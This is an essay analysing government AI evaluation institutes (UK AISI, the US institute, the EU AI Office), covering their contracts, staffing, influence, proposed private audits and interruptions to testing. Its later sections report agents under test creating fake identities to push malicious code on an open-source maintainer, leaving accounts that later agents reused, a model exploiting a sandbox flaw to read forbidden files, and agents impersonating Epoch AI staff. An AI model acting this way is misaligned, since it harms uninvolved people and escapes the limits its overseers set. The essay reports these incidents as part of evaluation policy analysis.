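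The EU AI Office began buying evaluations later. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a tender worth €9,080,000 in six lots. Five lots cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and wider risks to society. The sixth pays for software to run agentic evaluations.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, leads the group that won the CBRN lot. According to FAR.AI Staff's *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), its partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI. GovAI, Nemesys Insights and EquiStamp are subcontractors. The work lasts three years and includes modelling how an attack might happen, building benchmarks and testing models. FAR.AI was founded in 2022, before either the AI Office or AISI.

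The contract is useful to these organisations but probably too small to sustain them on its own. If the six lots were of equal size, the CBRN lot would be worth about €1.5 million. Split equally among six organisations over three years, that would give each about €84,000 a year, roughly the cost of one researcher.

The contract pays SecureBio both to adapt existing tests for the AI Office, including SecureBio's own Virology Capabilities Test, and to build new ones for threats those tests don't cover (SecureBio, 2026). The new tests are more likely to add to the field, though adapting the old ones gives a regulator evidence it did not have before.

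SecureBio had an earlier contract from the US institute but did not announce its value. The US Department of Commerce also signed agreements with five suppliers in August 2025 for tests of models' chemical and biological capabilities. GovContractFinder's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* lists Deloitte, the research organisation Battelle and Frontier Design Group among them. The ceiling is $3 million, but such agreements only set the terms for later orders and don't commit the government to buying anything.

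Some organisations have worked for more than one government body. Deloitte has supplied both the British and American governments, and SaferAI, which scored companies' safety policies, reviewed AISI's methods a few months before joining the European group. If several governments hire the same small organisations, their combined spending may buy fewer evaluations than the separate contracts suggest, because each organisation has a limited number of experts. New customers can still attract new suppliers. Technopolis, a consultancy known for studying research policy, announced in *AI safety project work* (2026) that it would work on the lot covering risks to society.

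### Public money and private money

The contracts are small compared with the private money available to evaluators. The table puts them next to some of the larger known sums, although the sums cover different periods and some of the money pays for other work.

| Money | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's whole budget | £66 million | Each year |
| The 17 British contracts | £19.1 million | July 2023 to October 2025 |
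| The EU AI Office's tender | €9.1 million | Three years |
| US agreements on chemistry and biology | Up to $3 million | Up to five years |
| Grant for METR and RAND's Canary project | $38 million | Announced in 2024 |
| Donors' commitments to METR | $71 million | Made over six months, to August 2026 |
| Private investment in Irregular | $80 million | Announced in 2025 |

The 17 contracts were worth roughly $25 million (at about $1.30 to the pound), less than the Canary grant alone. Developers don't publish what they spend on evaluation, but it could easily be more than that. For illustration, a company with 50 people testing its models, at £400,000 each in pay and other costs, would spend £20 million (about $26 million) every year, not counting computing power.

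The taskforce was already paying Trail of Bits in July 2023, whereas most of the large sums from private donors and investors came from 2024 onwards. In 2023, £164,700 could matter more to evaluation than several million pounds two years later, when suppliers had other customers.

Contracts are a small part of AISI's budget. The government's June 2025 Spending Review allocated it a further £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Even the planned £6.5 million a year for outside suppliers would be only about a tenth of the £66 million a year that AISI says it receives. Most of the state's effect on the supply of evaluators therefore probably comes from the people AISI employs directly.

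### How public money can move researchers without adding any

Economists have studied a similar problem in public spending on research. *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) found that when the US government spent more, part of the money raised the pay of existing scientists instead of funding more research, because most research spending goes on salaries and scientists take years to train. The effect was especially large in fields related to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Goolsbee estimated that ignoring it could make public research spending look 30% to 50% more effective than it was. Private companies also had to pay the higher wages, which discouraged them from doing their own research.

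How much of this happens depends on how readily people enter a field when pay rises. Economists measure this with an elasticity, e: if pay rises by 1%, the number of researchers rises by about e%. Total spending on salaries is pay multiplied by the number of researchers, so if spending grows by a factor G,

growth in researchers = G^(e/(1 + e))

If spending on evaluators doubles (G = 2) and e is 0.5, the number of evaluators grows by only 26% and their pay rises by 59%. If e is 2 instead, the number grows by 59% and pay rises by 26%.

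The supply of evaluators was probably inelastic in the summer of 2023, when few people knew how to test a model for dangerous abilities. It should have become more elastic since, because a good software engineer or biologist can learn the work faster than a student can become a physicist. AISI can also sponsor visas and hire technical staff of almost any nationality, so it has a larger pool of candidates, although hiring from abroad may take skilled people from other countries.

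Goolsbee's wage effect is unlikely to be large for AI companies, which can outbid a government department for almost anyone. Government hiring is more likely to hurt nonprofits. METR has said that difficulty hiring limits its research, so if AISI hires someone METR wanted, METR can do less research, even if nobody's pay changes.

Public money does not always replace private research. David, Hall and Toole (2000), in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?*, reviewed 35 years of statistical studies on this question. About a third found that public funding replaced private spending. This was more common in studies of individual companies than in studies of whole industries or countries, which also count the benefits to other companies.

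The review also explains that such studies can mislead because governments tend to fund companies with good ideas, and those companies would have spent more of their own money anyway. The same problem applies to AISI's suppliers. Irregular grew quickly after AISI hired it, but AISI presumably chose it because it already looked promising.

Displacement also depends on what the money buys. Prolific's contract covers about 20 uplift studies, with an average of 200 participants spending about four hours each, or about 16,000 hours in total. It also pays for 20 to 40 studies of how AI affects people, most with about 1,000 participants. These participants are members of the public who aren't giving up work as evaluators, so this spending displaces very little evaluation. Few nonprofits could afford studies on this scale. A contract for scarce experts in biological weapons is much more likely to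 take them away from another customer.

### Of 100 people at an institute, how many are extra?

If an institute employs 100 evaluators, but 60 of them would otherwise have done evaluation elsewhere, the institute has added only 40 evaluators to the field.

The addition is larger if other employers replace the people they lose. Suppose the 60 would have worked for METR, Apollo and various developers, and those employers fill half the gaps with people who are new to evaluation. The field then loses only 30 evaluators elsewhere, so the institute adds 70. In general, if N is the number of staff, s is the share who would have done evaluation anyway and r is the share of the gaps that newcomers fill,

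net addition = N × (1 − s × (1 − r))

| Share who would have done evaluation anyway (s) | Net addition if nobody fills the gaps | If newcomers fill half |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70 | 85 |
| 60% | 40 | 70 |
| 90% | 10 | 55 |

This count of people doesn't measure what they achieve. An evaluator may get more done at AISI, which runs large studies and has early access to models, than at a small nonprofit. A newcomer who replaces an experienced researcher will take time to become as useful.

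AISI's first researchers gained their experience elsewhere. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported on 7 September that its team had more than 50 years of combined experience with the most advanced AI. By 30 October the figure was 150 years (Hogarth 2023, *Frontier AI Taskforce*). Training could not have added roughly 100 years in less than two months, so the increase came from hiring people who already had the experience.

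But these people had not necessarily been evaluators. Some of the first recruits had worked at DeepMind or Microsoft. Others came from two safety nonprofits, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, or from a university group, the Center for Human-Compatible AI. The taskforce did not say what its recruits had been working on. Someone at DeepMind might have been testing models for danger or trying to make them more capable. Staff from the safety nonprofits would probably have stayed in safety research if they had not joined, but much of that research was not about evaluation.

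Some early arrangements took only part of a person's time. Yarin Gal became the taskforce's research director while remaining an associate professor at Oxford, and the founders of the Collective Intelligence Project came on secondment. Their other work continued in part, and they could take what they learned back to it. Nitarshan Rajkumar, at first the department's only researcher on advanced AI, had paused a PhD to work there.

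AISI's leaders came from different backgrounds. Jade Leung already worked on dangerous-capability evaluations at OpenAI, so she might well have continued that work without AISI. Adam Beaumont had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and it is harder to imagine him joining METR otherwise. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the wider staff as alumni of OpenAI and Google. Those backgrounds suggest that AISI moved existing experts, but they do not show what the staff would have done without it.

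The number of jobs elsewhere also limited how many of these people could have become evaluators without AISI. In 2023 METR and Apollo were tiny, and even in 2025 their combined staff was only about the size of AISI's technical safety team. They would have needed much more money to hire all of AISI's researchers. Developers could have hired them, but some researchers prefer to work outside the industry. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) emphasises that AISI's staff can study AI without the conflicts of interest they would face at a company. A researcher who wanted that independence and could not get a job at METR might have returned to a university and studied something else.

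An s of 60% is therefore plausible, though the evidence could support anything from about 40% to 80%. The share was probably highest among senior researchers who already knew the field, and lower among the engineers, biologists and security experts AISI hired as it grew. If so, AISI added more people to the field than its leadership would suggest, but the people it took from other employers were the hardest to replace.

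### Where people went afterwards

An institute can reverse displacement by training people who later leave for other evaluators. AISI has not published where its former staff work, so the evidence is limited to individual cases. J.J. Allaire left to found Meridian Labs and kept developing Inspect, so the field kept both him and the software. Leung has stayed, and became AISI's vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

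People have also moved between nonprofits, governments and companies in ways that a count of evaluators would not show. Paul Christiano, who had helped shape independent testing and sat on the British taskforce's advisory board, left his position as head of ARC to become head of AI safety at the US institute in 2024.

Matt Clifford, who had been vice-chair of the same board, took a lobbying job at Anthropic in 2026 while planning to remain chair of the research agency ARIA. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called this a clear conflict of interest and asked how the government would protect commercially valuable information. The same concern applies to AISI's testers, though Clifford was not one of them. If a tester joins a developer, that company's evaluations may improve, but the public loses an independent evaluator, and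 rivals may worry about what the tester learned from their models.

AISI could get a much better estimate of displacement from its own hiring records. It could compare the people it hired with those who narrowly missed out or turned down an offer, and find out what each group did over the next two years. If most of the people it did not hire became evaluators somewhere else, most of its staff probably would have done so without AISI. People who turned down an offer may already have had an evaluation job, so those who narrowly missed out would be the better comparison.

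## Did state backing make evaluation results carry more weight?

People may take a test result more seriously when a government backs it, even if a nonprofit could have run the same test. An institute has legitimacy, in this sense, if other people treat its results or its advice on testing as a reason to act. If the institutes had this legitimacy, they added something that METR and Apollo could not have supplied by hiring more staff.

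The institutes' legitimacy would show in how others responded to them. Developers might cite an institute's tests or change a release because of the results. Legislators might require evaluations based on the institutes' work, and other governments might set up their own institutes.

### Who acted on the institutes' results?

OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly credited the institutes with finding flaws that the companies then fixed. But Anthropic has also cited findings from METR, a private evaluator, when releasing models, so an evaluator can be publicly cited without state backing. The fixes are also weak evidence that the companies deferred to the institutes, because a company has good reason to repair its product whoever reports the problem. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release, which is better evidence of its testers' skill than of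 its authority.

The evidence that state backing gave results more weight would be stronger if a developer had cancelled or delayed a release because an institute judged the model too dangerous, but a public example is hard to find. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* makes only the general claim that AISI's findings help companies "make risk-aware deployment decisions". Apollo, a private evaluator, came closer to such an example when it advised Anthropic against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4. By late 2025, AISI had found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, and companies kept releasing new systems.

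The US government has directly changed at least one company's plans. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A company that obeys such a requirement is responding to state power, and it might obey regardless of what it thought of the government's tests.

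Imitation by other governments is the easiest sign to find. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count bodies like AISI in ten other countries, often set up with British help. That may be slightly too many, since the international network has only ten members, including the UK and the European Union. Either way, several governments clearly thought the model worth copying, but they could copy the organisation without giving AISI's results any special weight.

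### Where did the laws get their evaluations?

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. EU negotiators agreed the outline of that rule in December 2023, a month after the UK announced AISI. The institute had barely begun testing models, so it is very unlikely to have shaped the rule.

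The EU AI Act's code of practice, a guide to how developers can comply, came out in July 2025. Its origins are harder to trace because independent experts drafted it with comments from more than 1,000 parties. Developers who follow the code write a safety and security framework, much like the policies that twelve companies had already published.

The code's Appendix 3 also requires evaluations to have internal validity (the result isn't produced by a flaw in the test), external validity (it holds in real conditions) and reproducibility. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from NAAIMES, the international network of institutes, cites the appendix in a footnote. The institutes worked on all three problems, but so did private evaluators, and the concepts are much older than AI evaluation.

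*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach of California's law, SB 53, to an earlier study, the California Report on Frontier AI Policy. Legislators risked locking in bad rules if they acted early and leaving people exposed to serious harm if they waited. The law therefore lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence, and it gives government bodies the power to check the companies' claims.

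SB 53 turned something leading developers had done voluntarily since 2023 into a legal duty. The main visible source of its testing requirements is therefore the companies' own policies, which METR helped to invent. The institutes may still have helped indirectly by making legislators more comfortable with the idea that outsiders can test a model.

Singer and colleagues report that SB 53 inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' November 2026 article *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois went further by becoming the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's July 2026 article *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. This requirement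 is creating demand for independent auditors, whether or not a government institute tests the same models.

The institutes could later gain influence over these laws. SB 53 asks large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards, and NIST, the US institute's parent agency, writes such guidance. A developer could then cite the institute's methods to show that it had tested its models properly.

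### Classified tests, run by somebody else

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, assigns government testing of unreleased models to agencies other than the institute (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). Given its subject, the order would otherwise be the best American example of the institute's influence.

The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA lead the development of a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. They also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides which models have reached it. Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The order rules out any mandatory licence for releasing a model.

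NIST's director has only a consulting role, and the order does not name the US institute, but the institute may have helped establish the practice the order relies on. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIST already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. By 2026, asking a developer for early access was no longer unusual. The institute may therefore have made government testing normal enough for a more powerful agency to take over.

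The NSA's backing may not make evaluation results more credible. One objection, from a proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), is that the NSA helps to set the standard and then decides alone which models meet it. Developers can't examine classified tests or check that the agency treats every company alike, so they have less reason to volunteer for testing.

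The proposal would have government-funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University, do the technical assessment, while the NSA would still make the final decision. This outside check on one set of government tests would cost roughly $30 million to $75 million in the first year, three to seven times the US institute's current annual funding.

### What ten governments agreed on

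The network's members have tested AI agents together and written guidance for other evaluators. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes the joint exercise, in which Britain, Singapore and Japan led tests of whether agents leak sensitive information, help with fraud or create cybersecurity risks.

The network changed its name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a sharper focus on measurement, with Britain as coordinator. Members at the meeting agreed on some basic principles, including that evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as the models inside them. They left other questions open, including, according to the AI Security Institute, how to test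 whole systems.

Their first best-practice document followed in July 2026. It explains how an evaluator should use an existing automated test:

1. Decide why the evaluation is needed and define exactly what it should measure.
2. Choose benchmarks that measure it, and check that they aren't too easy or already in the model's training data.
3. Score every model in the same way. Prompts may differ if the aim is to find each model's best performance, since a prompt that suits one model can make another look weak.
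4. Record each change made while trying to improve performance, and why.
5. If another AI model grades the answers, compare its grades with human judgments on a representative sample.

A small calculation shows why the last step matters. Suppose the true share of good answers is p, and the grader passes a share s of good answers and a share f of bad ones. The reported score is then

reported score = p × s + (1 − p) × f

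If the grader passes 95% of good answers and 10% of bad ones, a model that is right 20% of the time scores 27%, and one that is right 60% of the time scores 61%. These scores overstate the weaker model's accuracy by seven points and the stronger model's by one. An evaluator can estimate the two pass rates by checking a sample by hand, then correct the scores.

This is sound advice, especially for a new evaluator, but the document leaves out most of the tests that matter for severe risks, including agentic evaluations, safeguard testing, uplift studies and tests of how a model is inclined to behave. It also doesn't cover how to build a test or interpret the results. NAAIMES refers readers to a NIST draft, a METR protocol and two academic papers for agentic evaluations, and to RAND for uplift studies. This means ten governments are sending evaluators to private organisations for guidance on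 some of the hardest problems.

The agreement of ten governments also does not amount to ten independent judgments, because much of the shared guidance may have started with one agency. The July document builds on the same NIST draft, *AI 800-2*, and NIST (2026) had already said that the consensus in San Diego reflected many of the US institute's own efforts, including this draft. That is still a real contribution by the US institute, and probably a larger one than its budget would suggest.

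Three members published shorter pieces alongside the document, which the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems. Canada's argued that evaluators should publish as much as possible but withhold dangerous data and details of attacks. France's advised evaluators with little time or money to ask first which decision a test would inform and what result would change that decision. The network plans to work on agents next, because a common method would be more valuable there.

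### Advice that nobody has to follow

The AI Security Institute has started to advise developers on more than testing. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026) argues that progress has outpaced several of the practices developers use to oversee their systems, and that risks now appear earlier, while a model is still in development. The paper followed a speech at the United Nations in which the prime minister promised to work towards principles and standards for the most capable AI.

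AISI wants to develop good practice with companies, which could later inform formal technical standards, and says it is not trying to "mandate requirements". This approach is a slow but realistic way to gain influence, because a voluntary standard can become hard to ignore once laws, insurers or large customers refer to it.

In December the AI Security Institute published a primer, *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2026), on how well people can tell what an AI system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. The institute warned that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could get worse as AI develops. Such advice is useful only if developers act on it before then, and it is too early to know whether they will.

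### Can a government's name reassure people too much?

Critics of the British arrangement point out that a company that disagrees with AISI can ignore it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in November 2026 that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither the disclosure of incidents nor any action "when public and company safety assessments differ". The lack of guaranteed action is the more serious problem for AISI's authority, because the institute has influence mainly when the company is already willing to listen.

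The company also has a say in whether its model is tested. Kelly reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI for the second time in a month. American testing has the same weakness. The Congressional Research Service warned that the executive order could miss dangerous models if major developers stayed out, the criteria were too narrow or the review was too short.

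The public may hear only that the government has tested a model. The British factsheet calls AISI's work "visible proof" of the country's commitment to responsible AI. The work does show that commitment, but the phrase could easily be read as a claim about the models. People who assume that a government test is thorough will be more reassured than they should be.

Suppose 10% of new models are dangerous in some respect, and a test catches 60% of those without ever flagging a safe one. If p is the share of dangerous models and c is the share of them that the test catches, the chance that a model is dangerous even though it passed is

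p × (1 − c) / (p × (1 − c) + 1 − p)

which comes to about 4.3%. Someone who believes that a government test must catch 95% of dangerous models would put the chance at about 0.6%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a trusted name could lead people to underestimate a risk about eightfold, even though the test really did reduce it.

AISI has said that its tests are not safety certificates, and it publishes unwelcome results. Computer Weekly quoted a minister praising AISI's trends report for putting "evidence, not speculation" at the centre of policy, but it also reported AISI's finding that every system the institute had tested was vulnerable to some kind of bypass.

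Defenders of the voluntary system also think compulsion would harm AISI. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that AISI should not become a regulator, because that would threaten its status as a trusted, independent technical body. This is plausible, because a developer may discuss a weakness frankly with a researcher who can help fix it, but involve its lawyers if that researcher can also fine the company.

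This is an argument only against making AISI the regulator. A law could still guarantee it access to models. Parliament could require developers to submit their most capable models to AISI for testing and give decisions about release to another body. The Tony Blair Institute itself favours a narrow law on frontier AI that leaves technical details to competent authorities. Developers might be a little less frank under such a law, but they could no longer refuse a test.

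### Private auditors with deeper access

The main alternative is for private auditors to examine developers, much as accountants examine a company's books. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) sets out the fullest version. Its co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo, GovAI and SaferAI, but nobody listed as working for a government institute. It calls for private auditors partly so that society doesn't depend entirely on governments having enough expertise, staff and speed.

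An auditor would check a developer's safety and security claims using information the public can't see. This could include a model's internal workings, how the developer trained the model and allocates computing power, records of internal decisions, and interviews with staff. The audit would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, information security, and social harms such as addiction.

It would also cover models that a company uses only internally, for which a test shortly before release can come too late. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Claude Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before its announcement.

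Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence they justify. At level 1, which they call the peak of practice at the time, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. Level 2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more private information and a broader look at the company. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to audit at level 3 or 4. METR's inspections of four companies, which began around the time of the proposal, were a step toward audits that justify more confidence.

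| | AISI's tests | US classified review | Proposed private audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines | A government institute | The NSA and other agencies | Independent private experts |
| What they examine | Mainly models, often before release | Models' cyber capabilities | The whole company, including internal use |
| Can the company refuse? | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless a law or contract requires an audit |
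| Who learns the result | The developer, and often the public | The government, and others "as appropriate" | The public in summary, with full reports for company boards and some regulators |
| Main threat to credibility | Dependence on goodwill | Secrecy | Dependence on the company's fees |

Audit fees create a serious conflict of interest. A company that pays for its own audit can choose an auditor who is likely to be lenient, and a strict auditor may lose the next contract. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties, a waiting period before people move between auditors and AI companies, and research into other ways to pay for audits. A state institute avoids this conflict because taxpayers fund it, although the government that controls its budget may have its own interests.

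Audits can also go out of date within days, because a company may change a model or its safeguards. Auditors would therefore state the conditions under which each conclusion holds and withdraw the conclusion once those conditions no longer apply. The same rule would improve government testing.

Private auditors would still need the state for much of their legitimacy. Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the accountants of listed American companies. The nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval over the nonprofit's standards. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest a similar arrangement for Britain, in which AISI would help define what evaluators must be able to do and the national accreditation service would certify the firms that qualify.

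A government could approve standards without running its own laboratory, as governments do in many industries. But officials who have never evaluated a model would find it difficult to judge whether a proposed test was any good. AISI and its American counterpart have given governments some of the knowledge needed to do this. That knowledge will matter more in Illinois once its audits begin and companies start looking for the cheapest auditor who meets the legal requirements.

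## What happened when government testing was interrupted?

If developers and other evaluators depended heavily on the institutes, interrupting government testing should have had visible effects. Developers might have postponed releases until testing resumed, or private evaluators might have taken over the work. Otherwise, some tests would not have been done.

Three interruptions offer rough evidence of how much the institutes contributed. In September 2026 AISI lost early access to new American models but kept its staff, software and private tests, so this case could show how much access alone mattered. From late July 2026 AISI stopped its riskiest hacking tests for about nine weeks, which could show whether anyone else was ready to run them. In 2025 the US institute changed its leadership, name and remit. Those changes lasted, so they could show the longer-term effects on an institute's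 published work.

### The White House request

AISI began losing access before the request became public. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving AISI access, although it gave access to comparable American organisations. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times called this a first for a major model. That can only be true since mid-2024, because developers released several models before they began sharing them with AISI. OpenAI was still cooperating, and AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September.

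On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) adds that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model".

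The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The 17 days are therefore the time between two newspaper reports. AISI had trouble getting Anthropic's new models for at least 40 days, counting from the release of Mythos 5.1. The reversal allowed developers to share their models but did not require them to.

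Developers released models without waiting for AISI. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the same day. Anthropic followed with Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5*). Only Sonnet 5.5 came out within the 17 days, but the White House had presumably made its request some time before Politico learned of it.

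Developers restrict access to a model when the US government requires it. In June 2026 the government imposed temporary export restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which cut off foreign users. By July it was also deciding which organisations could use the developers' most advanced models, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). AISI had no such power, and there is no public sign that a developer delayed a release so that AISI could test the model.

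### Who tested the September models?

The table compares the September releases with three from earlier in 2026. Developers do not always name every tester, so the lists may be incomplete.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Known outside testers before release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | April | AISI on hacking, the US institute on hacking and biology, Irregular on hacking |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June | METR, and SecureBio on biology |
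| Claude Opus 5 | July | AISI, on a cyber range |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | METR, on AI research |
| GPT-6 Astra | Early September | AISI |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | METR, on AI research, and Frontier Design |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Unclear, but reportedly not AISI |

The evidence is weakest for the two OpenAI models. Kelly reported that AISI would not get to test them, but that report relied on Politico's account of the White House request, and OpenAI did not confirm it.

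AISI's absence was not the reason METR tested Opus 5.5. METR had access for ten business days (METR, 2026), so it must have started by about 8 September to finish before the release. It had also tested Mythos 5.1 and earlier Anthropic models. METR used five tasks to study whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. It did not assess the model's alignment, and its research question did not cover hacking.

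Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design as another outside tester. Frontier Design appears to be the company that has an agreement with the US Department of Commerce for chemical and biological tests, so its work probably did not replace AISI's hacking tests either.

The clearest gap is in tests of extended cyberattacks. In July, Anthropic reported five of its own cyber evaluations of Opus 5 alongside AISI's test on a cyber range. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports four cyber capability evaluations and no cyber range test. The four evaluations were not a full substitute for one, because a model can solve separate hacking problems and still fail to carry out a long attack that combines the same skills.

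Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 had the strongest cyber abilities of any models it had released. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported that the new model matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation in the document, again citing internal tests. Readers therefore had less independent evidence about models' hacking abilities while those abilities were improving.

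Anthropic still included external tests of Mythos 5.1's safeguards, and one outside partner saw the model exploit a sandbox flaw to read files it should not have been able to access. Some of the difference between the two documents is also unrelated to AISI. CyScenarioBench, a benchmark Anthropic used for Opus 5, is also missing from the Mythos 5.1 list.

AISI could still test Opus 5.5 after its release, but without special access it would have had to do so with customers' safeguards in place. Access to Mythos 5.1 was harder to replace because Anthropic initially gave the model only to American organisations. The public could use Fable 5.1, which is the same underlying model, but its additional safeguards block many of the tasks a hacking test requires.

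The US government may have run some of the missing tests itself. In August it had completed a voluntary framework for testing AI models' hacking ability (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). Such tests would have informed American officials, but not necessarily the public or other governments. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, pointed out that AISI has more overall capacity than its US counterpart, so an American review may have covered less.

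### When AISI stopped its own tests

AISI had already paused some of its cyber testing because of the July 2026 incident in which agents under test acted against real people. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a research system on 28 July, and AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. One agent had created fake identities to try to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

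Ten of the test's 122 runs included unsanctioned actions. They occurred in nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 (about 21%) and one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (about 3%). These rates don't reliably indicate how often the models would behave this way elsewhere, partly because the runs were not independent. One agent left messages and accounts on GitHub that later agents found and used.

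AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and they had not broken out of their sandbox. AISI had not told them to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible to solve within the rules, but agents misbehaved even in runs where they had what they needed.

AISI admitted that it had judged open internet access acceptable for weaker models and had not reconsidered soon enough. It then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that it could resume most of its evaluation work after three changes, which it had made with help from the National Cyber Security Centre:

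- Staff must now justify giving an agent internet access, and can limit what it reaches.
- Monitoring follows a test as it runs and can flag or block actions outside the task.
- Evaluators assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions, limit the possible damage in advance and check that the intended solution works.

Developers kept releasing models during the pause. AISI still examined GPT-6 Astra, but presumably without the tests it considered too risky to run.

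Private evaluators were not obviously ready to take over the riskiest tests. The developers had already experienced similar incidents, and at least one private evaluator did soon afterwards. In October 2026, agents probed the website of the research organisation Epoch AI and impersonated staff during an evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that the agents did not reach private data. An evaluator that took over AISI's tests would therefore have needed to solve the same security problem.

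The pause also makes the White House episode harder to interpret. AISI's incident happened on a cyber range, the kind of test missing from the Mythos 5.1 system card. Anthropic's decision not to share the model is well documented, but AISI might not have tested it on a range even if Anthropic had shared it in August. The range test could be missing because of that decision, the pause or both.

AISI partly made up for the tests it didn't run during the pause by improving its methods and publishing what it had learned, including mistakes that other evaluators could easily have made. It also planned to have METR review the incident. According to NIST, the US institute has since published its own practices for responding to incidents during AI training and evaluation.

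### The US institute after 2024

The disruption in the US lasted much longer. Before it began, the US institute published joint tests with AISI in late 2024 and stronger attacks on AI agents in January 2025. Its first director left in February, soon after the change of president, and the Commerce Department renamed the institute in June.

Its parent agency, NIST, was also short of permanent leaders. In June 2025, it listed acting officials in several posts, including chief financial officer, chief counsel and director of standards coordination (NIST, 2025). The effects of these vacancies are difficult to separate from those of the new administration's policies.

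The institute kept its core mission under a new name, according to MacKenzie in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, but its new remit gave more attention to foreign competition. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* lists assessing the adoption of foreign AI systems among the institute's tasks.

The institute's published work changed in the same direction. In 2026 it assessed two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, the latter jointly with AISI. NIST notes that GLM-5.2 was an open-weight model. Anyone could download it, so other evaluators could have tested it without the institute. The institute's early access to American models is much harder for others to replace.

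The institute continued to test American models, but the public learned about the tests mainly from the developers. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, for example, includes sections on the institute's biology and cyber evaluations. A developer's summary is better than none, but it is less independent than the institute's own reports of 2024. Counting only the institute's publications would overstate how much its testing had declined.

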